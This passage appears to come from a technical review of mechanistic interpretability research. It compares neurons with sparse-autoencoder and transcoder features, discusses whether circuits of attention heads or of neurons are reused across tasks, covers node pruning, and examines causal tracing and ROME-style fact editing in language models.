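Some neurons in Arora and colleagues' agreement circuits have a clear meaning. For example, neuron 4140 in layer 17 is active on plural nouns in several languages. Others are harder to describe because a neuron in a gated MLP can have large negative values as well as large positive ones, and the two often occur on different kinds of text. Neuron 13476 in layer 30 is positive at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural verbs and nouns in other languages. Both involve plurals, so this might be one idea in two forms. It is less obvious why neuron 12056 in layer 19 is negative on plural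 subjects in English and positive on plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese.

A description based on general text can also miss what a neuron does in a particular task. Arora and colleagues ran the chat model on 10,000 addition problems and looked for neurons whose attribution depended on the last digit of the sum. They found at least one for each digit. One neuron was linked to sums ending in 7, and its automatic description refers to years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts on American presidents. The description has some basis, since those years also end in 7, but readers would be unlikely to guess from it that the neuron helps with addition.

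*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compares neurons with SAE features on a standard set of interpretability tests. One test measures how well a simple classifier can detect a concept from the units' activations. In a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, neurons scored 0.876 and SAE features 0.879. But neurons in a model with random weights scored 0.837, so most of the score does not depend on what the model has learned. Manual inspection is more informative. Ye and colleagues found understandable concepts almost as easily among the neurons as among the features.

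Neurons and learned features may be less different than these comparisons assume. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders, which are networks that imitate an MLP using learned features. Many of the features were close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these copies accounted for 58% of feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. This is compatible with Ye and colleagues' finding that most transcoder features have no close match among the neurons, because the copies are a minority of the features but are active much more often than the rest.

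This overlap may help explain why Arora and colleagues found the same groups as a study that used transcoders. But Shabalin and Piotrowski found almost no copies in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B. They suggest that neurons there may each have more meanings, which would make a transcoder less likely to copy them.

They also tested directly whether neurons have a single meaning, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate units. An automated test measured how easily text that activates a unit can be told apart from other text. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came only from a unit's strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range of activations. A researcher who looks only at the top examples, as many tools encourage, will therefore probably think a neuron is simpler than it is.

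Neurons also did badly on very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The text that most strongly activated the feature contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the figure for neurons was close to zero. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure that the model represents these phrases as separate units, since a transcoder could learn features that the model doesn't use.

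Sometimes the right unit may be a small group of neurons. Suppose one neuron responds to "red" and "Monday", and another to "red" and "copper". Each neuron alone is ambiguous, but both are active together only for "red". Ablating the first neuron to remove "red" would also damage the model's handling of "Monday", which is a serious problem for the kind of editing that Marks and colleagues did with their classifier.

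Shabalin and Piotrowski found something similar when Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red". The model activated three neurons in layer 22 that each had other meanings too, and no neuron in that layer was just for "red". Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons had a cleaner meaning, and some responded only to "red". When the matching feature was also active, one neuron's activations formed a cluster separate from its unrelated uses.

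Larger models may not need to share neurons in this way as much. Many recent ones use a mixture-of-experts design, which has many more neurons but uses only some of them for each token. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, the best neuron's top example contained the two-word phrase in 20.1% of cases. That is far below the transcoders' rate in ordinary models, but much higher than the near-zero rate for ordinary neurons.

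## Do circuits of heads and circuits of neurons support the same conclusions?

Researchers often describe a circuit as the part of a model that performs a task. By that description, the same nodes should matter on most examples of the task, and ablating them should harm that task more than others. Li and Subramani tested both expectations by applying the same procedure at two levels of granularity. Circuits of attention heads and whole MLPs were consistent across examples but not specific to a task. When the circuits were made of MLP neurons, they were much more task-specific but shared few neurons from one example to the next.

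The two levels therefore seem to support opposite conclusions about whether a model has separate mechanisms for each task, but some of the contrast probably comes from differences other than node size. With one of the experiment's two attribution methods, the component circuits included most of each model's MLPs, while the neuron circuits included about 1% of the neurons and no attention heads.

### One procedure, two kinds of node

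Li and Subramani used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, along with Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (IOI), multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in the prompt, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions. For each task, they searched for circuits on 1,000 examples and tested them on 200 others.

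They scored the nodes with EAP-IG, short for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Despite its name, the method can score nodes as well as edges. Let $a_c(x)$ and $a_c(x')$ be the activation of node $c$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, $z$ and $z'$ the token vectors of those prompts, and $L$ the log-probability of the right answer. The score is

$$\text{score}_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big) \cdot \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=0}^{4} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{5}(z - z')\big)}{\partial a_c}$$

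EAP-IG averages the gradient over five runs, one on the corrupted prompt and the others on blends that are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% clean. It blends the prompts at the start of the model, whereas the version of Integrated Gradients described in the previous section moves a node's own activation from one value to the other.

Li and Subramani also repeated the whole study with RelP. At the neuron level, they read each MLP before its down-projection, as Arora and colleagues had done. They kept the highest-scoring 10% of nodes for each example, then built the task's circuit from the nodes kept in at least half of the examples.

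### Reuse, necessity and specificity

Reuse measures how much of an average example's circuit belongs to the task's circuit. If $C_i$ is the circuit for example $i$ and $S$ is the task's circuit, then

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Suppose a task has four examples and each example's circuit has four nodes.

| Example | Its circuit | Share that is in the task's circuit |
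|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 3/4 |
| 2 | A, B, C, E | 3/4 |
| 3 | A, B, F, G | 2/4 |
| 4 | A, C, H, I | 2/4 |

Only A, B and C appear in at least half of the examples' circuits, so they form the task's circuit and reuse is 62.5%. If a node had to appear in every example's circuit, only A would qualify and reuse would be 25%.

Necessity measures whether ablating the task's circuit does more damage than ablating a random set of other nodes, with the same number of heads and MLPs where possible:

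$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{control ablated}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{circuit ablated}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{intact}}}$$

If the intact model gets 80% right, ablating the control set leaves 60%, and ablating the circuit leaves 20%, necessity is 0.5. The specificity gap compares the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the damage from ablating other tasks' circuits. In this example, ablating the task's own circuit lowers accuracy by 60 points, so if ablating the other five tasks' circuits lowers it by 25 points on average, the gap is 35 points. A gap of zero means that ablating the task's own circuit does no more damage than ablating another task's circuit does on average.

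| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

High reuse doesn't imply that a circuit matters. The component circuits that Li and Subramani found with RelP had a median reuse of 78.4%, but ablating them did only slightly more damage than ablating random nodes. Components can also recur before a model has learned a task. In OLMo 2 1B, a small model with public training checkpoints, a stricter measure of component reuse was highest early in training, when the model was near chance on addition, the ARC questions and the colour questions.

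The neuron circuit for IOI is an exception to the pattern in the table, because ablating it left IOI accuracy unchanged. A follow-up experiment with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Ablating the 256 features shared by at least half of the IOI examples also had no effect on accuracy. But ablating each example's highest-scoring features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, dividing its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. A circuit made of the components that most examples share would therefore omit the features that select the name.

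SAE features otherwise behaved much like neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, compared with at least 91% on every task for components. As a share of the intact model's accuracy, the specificity gap was 28.3% for features, 29.7% for neurons and about zero for components. Learned features were therefore about as specific as neurons but lacked the consistency of components. A larger SAE didn't increase reuse on the three tasks where it was tested.

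The feature circuits had about a tenth as many nodes as the neuron circuits but did similar damage. Part of this size difference comes from the set-up, because Li and Subramani kept 10% of all neurons for each example but only 10% of the features whose activations differed between the two prompts. They therefore started with roughly 1,100 to 3,100 features per example, compared with about 24,000 neurons.

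### How much of the model each ablation removed

Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLPs, so the top 10% of its components is 24 nodes. With EAP-IG, an example's circuit included 20 to 24 of the MLPs on average, depending on the task. Any two sets of 24 MLPs chosen from 26 share at least 22, so their Jaccard index (shared nodes divided by nodes in at least one set) would be at least 22/26, or about 0.85. In the Gemma models, the circuits for Boolean logic and IOI were identical, so ablating one could not do more damage than ablating the other.

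The lack of specificity is less surprising given that removing most of a model's MLPs would probably break almost any task, as it did for IOI in GPT-2 small. Having most of the MLPs in the circuit also affects the measure of necessity, because the control set can only include nodes from outside the circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, the addition circuit contained all 28 MLPs, which left none for the control. The necessity of the EAP-IG component circuits is therefore probably overstated.

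RelP's results fit this explanation. Its circuits for the Gemma models contained only about 4 to 13 of the 26 MLPs, and the average specificity gap in those models was around 13 points, compared with about 1 point for EAP-IG. In the Llama and Qwen models, most RelP circuits still contained over half of the MLPs, and the gap stayed near zero. But the large number of MLPs can't explain everything. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 5% of components, the EAP-IG circuits were still not specific, except for IOI in the Gemma models. In Gemma, these smaller circuits have at most about 13 nodes, so they leave at least roughly half of the 26 MLPs running.

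The neuron ablations were much smaller. The average neuron circuit in Gemma 2 2B had 2,242 of the model's 239,616 neurons. When Li and Subramani raised the share of neurons they kept for each example from 10% to 30%, the circuits grew and the average specificity gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points with EAP-IG, and from 26.8 to 14.8 with RelP. Neuron circuits were still clearly more specific at that size, but the amount of the model removed seems to matter. An experiment that ablated the same share of the MLPs at both levels would better isolate the effect of granularity.

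Such an experiment would also have to account for the attention heads. The component circuits include heads, while the neuron circuits consist only of parts of MLPs and leave every head running. IOI depends heavily on attention, so for that task the two kinds of circuit describe partly different computations.

### Consistent MLPs with inconsistent neurons

Findings of high MLP reuse and low neuron reuse can both be accurate. Each MLP in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons. Suppose each addition problem relies on a different set of 100 neurons in the same MLP. The MLP would appear in every problem's circuit, but few of its neurons would appear in more than one or two circuits.

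Addition gives some reason to expect this. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found neurons whose importance depended on the last digit of the sum. A neuron that matters only for sums ending in 7 would be important on about a tenth of random addition problems, so it would miss the 50% threshold, even though ten such neurons, one for each digit, could be essential to how the model adds. Low reuse would then show that the task has several cases, which a more flexible definition of a circuit could accommodate. Li and Subramani themselves suggest that a circuit might be better understood as a fuzzy set of nodes that varies with the input.

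The same is largely true of specificity. Two tasks may use the same MLP but rely on different neurons within it, and so not share a computation. The component-level result shows that researchers can't separate these tasks by ablating whole MLPs, but it doesn't show that the model handles them in the same way.

### Ablation type, attribution method and noise

The type of ablation explains little of the contrast between components and neurons. The main results come from setting activations to zero. When Li and Subramani used average activations instead, the specificity gaps were 1.6 points for components and 36.1 for neurons with EAP-IG, and 6.9 and 30.7 with RelP.

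Changing the attribution method changed the nodes in a component circuit more than changing the task did. Component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP for the same task and model had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for different tasks averaged 0.56. Both methods still found the same general contrast between components and neurons, so that contrast is better supported than the list of nodes in any particular circuit.

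At the neuron level, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.16. Circuits for different tasks overlapped by at most 0.19, except for the two closely related ARC tasks. Low overlap between tasks is weak evidence that neuron circuits are task-specific, because circuits for the same task also overlap little when different methods find them. The ablation results are much better evidence for this.

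Some of the inconsistency between examples could also be noise. Suppose the cut-off for entering a circuit is a score of 0.0100, and two neurons score 0.0101 and 0.0099. A 2% error in each score could reverse which one gets in. A neuron-level analysis ranks hundreds of thousands of nodes, so many could lie close to the cut-off. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) identifies choosing a subset as a source of instability in circuit discovery, because it turns small changes in scores into different circuits. The paper also found variance in GPT-2 small when it measured effects by exact patching, so better gradient estimates wouldn't remove all of the variance. It lists as a limitation that its stability measures treat all edges as equally important, while weighted measures might reveal a stable core. Reuse has the same limitation, because it counts a neuron that barely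 passes the cut-off as much as the most important one.

Better attribution can reduce some of this noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that EAP-IG finds quite different circuits when researchers resample the data, and proposes a variant whose circuits are at least as stable and about as faithful. But Seth and colleagues describe EAP-IG's circuits as highly stable under resampling. Both findings could be true, since a method could choose the same heads and MLPs each time but different connections between them.

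Circuit size is another source of disagreement. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied settings such as the metric, the ablation and the threshold for finding IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, and converted each circuit into a short statement about its size and which layers it mostly used. Across 7,561 combinations of settings, the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges, and 73% of pairs gave different statements. Among pairs of equal-sized circuits, only 27% gave different statements, a larger reduction than fixing any single setting produced.

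Li and Subramani found higher reuse for components than for neurons at every circuit size they tried, so their main result doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. Noise is unlikely to explain all of the low reuse among finer units. In the IOI experiment, ablating each example's own features had a very large effect, which would be surprising if the method had picked those features mostly by chance.

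### Do shared heads mean a shared algorithm?

Earlier work on circuit reuse had treated overlap as evidence that a model solves different tasks in the same way. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared indirect object identification (IOI) with the Colored Objects task in GPT-2 Medium. A typical Colored Objects prompt starts with a similar question and its answer. It then lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, followed by a question about the pencil's colour. The correct continuation is "Blue".

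The circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) and Colored Objects were both traced by path patching, keeping the most important 2% of heads. The circuits shared 25 of the 32 heads compared (78%). In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word and late mover heads copy an answer from the prompt. The circuits differ mainly in the heads between these two stages. In IOI, inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, whereas in Colored Objects, other heads signal to the mover heads which object the question is about.

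Li and Subramani object that a shared node might be necessary for every task. Their component circuits overlapped even between addition and science questions, which have no obvious algorithm in common, so overlap alone is not a good reason to infer a shared algorithm. But most of the overlap they found was in MLPs, while Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads and let the MLPs run normally.

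In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits that EAP-IG found for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLPs. Only three were attention heads, although each task's circuit contained roughly 30 to 45 heads. One of the three mostly attended to the start-of-text token. Another attended to relevant tokens in several tasks, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition and 47% on the names in IOI. The third split its attention between the start-of-text token and the rest of the prompt, and attended more to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions than most heads did.

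Merullo and colleagues also compared the IOI circuit with the circuits for two less similar tasks. It shared only 3 of the 18 components in the circuit for greater-than, the year-completion task, and 4 of the 16 in the circuit for naming a country's capital. These comparisons are small, and the circuits included MLPs as well as heads, but they suggest that a 78% overlap between heads isn't typical of pairs of tasks in general.

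An intervention provides stronger evidence than the overlap. GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the Colored Objects questions correctly, and its wrong answers were always one of the other two colours in the question. The inhibition heads from the IOI circuit were active but spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues edited the attention patterns of three inhibition heads and one negative mover head so that each attended equally to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

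Editing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%. When the researchers edited both kinds of head, the movers attended less to the wrong colours, as the account of IOI predicts. The experiment shows that the later heads respond to an inhibition signal in both tasks, which a list of shared heads could not establish. It doesn't show that the model can identify the wrong answers, because the researchers had to supply them.

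Li and Subramani found some evidence that the remaining heads are not specific to a task. For each pair of tasks, they ablated the components that were in one task's circuit but not the other's. These exclusive sets contained many of the heads, but ablating them harmed the other tasks about as much as their own. The exception was addition, where ablating the exclusive components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

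A lack of shared heads can also be misleading. In GPT-2 XL, none of the ten heads with the largest direct effects on IOI were among the top ten for Colored Objects. But Merullo and colleagues found that several of the IOI heads acted as movers on both tasks. A larger model has more heads that can do similar work, so it may use a similar algorithm for two tasks without using the same heads.

### Removing neurons that coarse circuits keep

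Haider and colleagues argue that circuits of whole components retain many neurons that the task doesn't require. Their method, multi-granular node pruning, searches over attention layers, MLPs, heads and neurons at once. Each node has a mask that mixes its activations from the clean and corrupted prompts, like the masks that Ahmad and colleagues trained for OV and MLP directions. A node with a mask of 0 passes on only its activation from the corrupted prompt. Training adjusts the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original and favour the right answer, with a penalty for every node that remains. After training, each mask becomes 0 or 1, and removing an MLP also removes all its neurons.

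The table compares their method with edge pruning on three tasks in GPT-2 small. Edge pruning learns masks for the connections between heads and MLPs. A lower KL divergence means the circuit's predictions are closer to the full model's.

| Task and method | Heads removed | MLPs removed | Hidden neurons removed | Edges removed | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, edge pruning | 43.1% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% | 0.169 | 95.2% |
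| IOI, node pruning | 76.4% | 50.0% | 73.6% | 93.7% | 0.466 | 95.8% |
| Gendered pronouns, edge pruning | 72.2% | 0% | 0% | 98.9% | 0.070 | 98.8% |
| Gendered pronouns, node pruning | 77.8% | 75.0% | 91.1% | 94.7% | 0.337 | 98.4% |
| Greater-than, edge pruning | 75.0% | 0% | 0% | 98.8% | 0.044 | 97.0% |
| Greater-than, node pruning | 93.8% | 50.0% | 90.9% | 99.2% | 0.048 | 99.2% |

The zeros for edge pruning are not evidence that the neurons are necessary, because the method has no way to discard individual neurons, which is a real limitation. It has no masks for neurons, so Haider and colleagues counted a node as removed only if it had no remaining connections into or out of it. Under this substitute measure, an MLP with a single path through it counts as retaining all 3,072 of its neurons.

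The node-pruned circuits were also less faithful than the edge-pruned ones. Their KL divergence was almost three times as high on IOI and nearly five times as high on gendered pronouns. Accuracy doesn't show this difference because it only records which of two answers scores higher. On IOI, the node-pruned circuit had a logit difference of 5.0, compared with 3.6 for the edge-pruned circuit. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for the full model on similar sentences. The node-pruned circuit may well be more confident than the original model because the training objective rewards a clear preference for the right answer.

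It is therefore uncertain how many of the removed neurons the model uses on these two tasks. The evidence that the removed neurons are unnecessary is strongest on greater-than, where node pruning removed half of the MLPs and 90.9% of the hidden neurons but had nearly the same KL divergence as edge pruning and higher accuracy.

According to the paper's summary, the method prunes 33.34% more MLPs and 59.8% more neurons than earlier methods in the least favourable case. Both figures are percentage-point differences from a third method, DiscoGP, which uses zero ablation. The 59.8-point difference is for the 768 coordinates of each MLP's output. For the hidden neurons, the smallest difference from any earlier method was 73.6 points.

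Counting edges instead of nodes reverses the ranking on two of the tasks, IOI and gendered pronouns. Node pruning kept more edges than edge pruning on both, partly because Haider and colleagues assumed that all the remaining nodes were connected to each other. When they pruned edges as a second step in a separate run, the share of edges removed for IOI rose from 93.4% to 97.1%. Which of two circuits looks smaller can therefore depend on whether researchers count nodes or edges.

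That choice also affects how well a circuit appears to work. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models in two ways. The first test kept only the connections that the search had selected. The second kept every outgoing connection of any node at the start of a selected connection, and gave accuracies up to 85 percentage points higher. A node-level circuit usually keeps all the connections between its nodes, so a good score supports the choice of nodes but gives little evidence about which connections matter.

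The node-pruned IOI circuit also differs from the one that Wang and colleagues found by hand. It has no attention heads in layers 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 11, counting from zero, which contain eight of the 26 heads in the hand-found circuit, including S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10. Those eight heads may still matter, because a removed head still passes on its activation from the corrupted prompt, including any information that prompt shares with the original. Training can also select other heads that produce the right answer instead.

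The success of node pruning may be compatible with the low neuron reuse that Li and Subramani found. On IOI, Haider and colleagues found that 34 heads and one fixed set of 9,735 neurons (26% of the model's hidden neurons) were enough to get the right name on 95.8% of test prompts. A set that large could work across the whole task even if each prompt relied on a different small part of it, because it can include neurons that matter only for some names or sentence templates.

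## Where are facts stored, and how did the answer depend on the site tested?

A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" must store this fact somewhere in its weights. Since 2022, researchers have looked for facts in the residual stream, module outputs, whole layers and the weights themselves, and the answer has depended on which of these they tested. This is partly because most of these experiments change activations, which can show where information about Seattle is present while the model runs. But a module may have that information only because it received it from an earlier one.

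### Causal tracing

The best-known answer comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, causal tracing, patches activations from a clean run into a corrupted one. They corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the token vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model loses much of its information about what the sentence describes. If restoring a clean activation makes "Seattle" likely again, that activation carries enough information to recover part of the answer.

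Across 1,000 factual statements that the model completed correctly, the correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. The table shows how much of this gap each kind of restoration recovered at its peak.

| What they restored | Where the effect peaked | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after one layer | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 points |
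| MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 points |
| Attention outputs of ten neighbouring layers | Last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | 8.0 points |
| Attention outputs of ten neighbouring layers | Last subject token only | 1.6 points |

Restoring the residual stream after layer 15 brings back everything that earlier layers wrote at that token. The first row therefore shows that useful information was present by layer 15, but not which layer supplied it. To find the source, Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single output had a negligible effect, so they restored outputs from ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs then recovered about four times as much as restoring attention outputs.

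Another test by Meng and colleagues supported the role of the MLPs. They restored the residual stream at an early layer but held the later MLPs at that token at their corrupted values. The restoration lost its effect, so a clean early state helps only if later MLPs can process it. Holding the attention outputs fixed did not have a similar effect.

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention in later layers copies their summed output to the end of the prompt. The decisive activations aren't always at the last token, though. In a prompt about who makes Windows Media Player, they were at "Windows".

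### What a window of layers can localise

The window centred on layer 17 covers layers 13 to 22. If the MLP in layer 20 alone supplied the fact, all ten windows that include it, centred on layers 15 to 24, would restore the answer equally well. A peak at layer 17 therefore doesn't show that layer 17 itself is special. One decisive MLP is unlikely anyway, because single MLPs had almost no effect. The experiment supports the weaker claim that several MLPs in this region can together recover about a third of the lost probability.

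Even the height of the peak depends on the window. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* restored each MLP in GPT-2 XL separately and summed the effects of neighbouring layers. Restoring the same layers together gave a peak 1.40 times as high as the summed effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The layers may do something together that none can do alone. Restoring a window also keeps corrupted information from re-entering through the layers inside it, which restoring a single layer can't do.

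The type of corruption had a larger effect. When the researchers replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, instead of adding noise, the clear peak around layer 16 mostly disappeared. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. The researchers suspect that noise puts the model in a state that ordinary text never produces.

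The evidence for the last subject token varied too. With replacement and probability as the measure, the effects at that token totaled 4.33 times those at the subject's middle tokens. With noise and the logit difference, the ratio was 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total.

Later work still restores windows of several layers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies causal tracing to models that fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. It restores ten layers at a time because restoring a single layer's MLP or attention output has too weak an effect to recover the answer. It finds that factual recall in these models is spread over more layers and token positions.

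Tracing can also locate the same fact in different layers, depending on the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a prompt calling it the most iconic structure in the city. Three prompts about one fact are weak evidence of how common this is, but they show that a single trace can be a poor guide to which layer to edit.

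### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

Meng and colleagues tested their account by changing facts in the weights. Their method, ROME, edits the down-projection of one MLP. Let $k$ be the MLP's hidden activation at the last subject token, and let $v$ be a new MLP output that makes the model give a chosen false answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. ROME replaces the matrix with

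$$\hat{W}_{\text{out}} = W_{\text{out}} + \frac{(C^{-1} k^\top)(v - k W_{\text{out}})}{k\, C^{-1} k^\top}$$

where $C$ records how strongly the neurons are active together on ordinary text. Multiplying $k$ by the new matrix gives exactly $v$. If $C$ is the identity matrix and $k = (1, 0)$, a different subject with the activation $(0, 1)$ gets the same output as before.

After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in almost every case, and on 96.4% of rephrased prompts. Edits around layer 18, close to the peak in the traces, carried over best to rephrased prompts. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stored facts.

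That comparison averaged over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. ROME and its successor MEMIT edit within layers 4 to 9, but for many of these facts the traces peaked in other layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit at a given layer should work better for facts with a strong trace there.

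A larger tracing effect did not mean a more successful edit. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in edit success they could predict from the choice of layer, with and without the tracing result.

| Goal of the edit | Method | Layer alone | Layer and tracing |
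|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | ROME | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Insert a false answer, tested on rephrased prompts | ROME | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Erase the fact | ROME | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| Produce the right answer despite noise on the subject | Fine-tuning of five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

The first row is less striking than it looks because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left few failures for tracing to predict. The 94.7% probably reflects mainly how badly edits to the last layer went. But tracing also added little in the other rows, where the choice of layer left more variation to explain. The largest gain, 3.2 percentage points, came from an editing task that Hase and colleagues designed to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible.

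A fact might also be spread so widely that an edit to any layer changes part of it. To check this, Hase and colleagues repeated the ROME analysis on the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. For these facts, tracing added 0.2 percentage points. The main result also held with other window sizes, with GPT-2 XL, and when they located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them.

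### Locating and editing as different questions

Hase and colleagues think tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact, not where changing the weights would best alter the model's answer. An edit can write a new answer strongly enough to override what other layers add, even if the original fact is stored elsewhere. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong, and they credit it with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

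Hase and colleagues summarise their explanation as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact. Both papers cite the same 2021 study of BERT, an older model. Meng and colleagues take it as evidence that changing the order of a transformer's layers makes little difference, but Hase and colleagues take it as evidence that swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage. Hase and colleagues therefore find their own explanation surprising and leave it for others to test.

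If the two questions differ, a successful edit is also poor evidence of where a fact is stored. Wang and Veitch (2025) make this argument more generally in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. They searched for the best possible edit to a model's internal representations at a given location and found that edits at random locations could change a behaviour as effectively as aligning the whole model. This weakens the support that ROME's success gave to the original account, but it also means that the mismatch Hase and colleagues found doesn't refute causal tracing.

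Researchers can compare candidate layers by editing them. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces causal tracing on Gemma 2 2B and edits layers 3 to 10, where the results of holding the MLPs fixed and holding attention fixed differed most. It also makes the same 1,000 edits in each of eight candidate bands of layers, which gives more direct evidence than tracing about where to edit.

### Paths through whole layers

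Causal tracing restores an activation and then runs all the later layers, so it doesn't show which of those layers are necessary for the answer. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can answer. They patched the residual stream between whole layers at the subject's tokens, using 2,000 prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

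For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first found the earliest layer after which the subject needed no more processing. To do this, they copied the state of the subject's tokens at that layer into every later layer and checked that the model still answered "German". On average, that layer was 4.6 in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen.

They then tried to skip layers before that point. In one example, the path consists of layers 4 and 8. Layer 4 receives the original token vectors for "Angela Merkel", and layer 8 receives the output of layer 4. The layers in between receive activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answers "German", it does not need the skipped layers' processing of "Angela Merkel". The search starts from the token vectors and skips as many layers as possible at each step.

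| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the path, counting the token vectors as a layer | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different path that also works | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average layer where the different path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

Hochman and colleagues found the alternative paths by letting the search continue into deeper layers. For about a third of the prompts, they could also combine the start of one path with the end of the other. This redundancy resembles self-repair, but it concerns how the model processes the subject before the answer reaches the end of the prompt.

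These results show that a peak in a trace doesn't imply that one layer, or one fixed band of layers, holds the fact. A band can be enough to restore an answer even though other layers could also produce it. The evidence for redundancy is stronger than the evidence for gaps, at least in Llama, where two-thirds of the paths skipped nothing. Meng and colleagues had already suggested that the information builds up over several layers, and these results don't contradict that part of their account. Hochman and colleagues didn't separate MLPs from attention, so their experiment can't show whether MLPs are the main source of facts.

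It isn't clear that a model ever uses the deeper paths in an ordinary run, and Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that these paths may be leftovers from training. The depth of the paths depends on the patch. In Llama, the alternative paths ended at layer 13.9 on average when the skipped layers received activations about someone else, and at layer 17.7 when they received a copy of the subject's own earlier state, although the length of the paths hardly changed.

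The end of a path isn't always where the model gets the answer, either. Hochman and colleagues took the subject's state at the end of each Llama path, copied it into all later layers, and replaced the earlier states with ones about another subject. The model then failed to give the right answer in 44.5% of cases, apparently because later tokens also rely on what they read from the subject in earlier layers. A researcher who restores only the final state would miss this.

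Hochman and colleagues suggest that their findings explain the mismatch between tracing and editing. An edit may succeed because it changes a step the model needs, regardless of where the fact is stored. This is plausible, but they didn't edit any facts to test it.

### Swapping weights instead of activations

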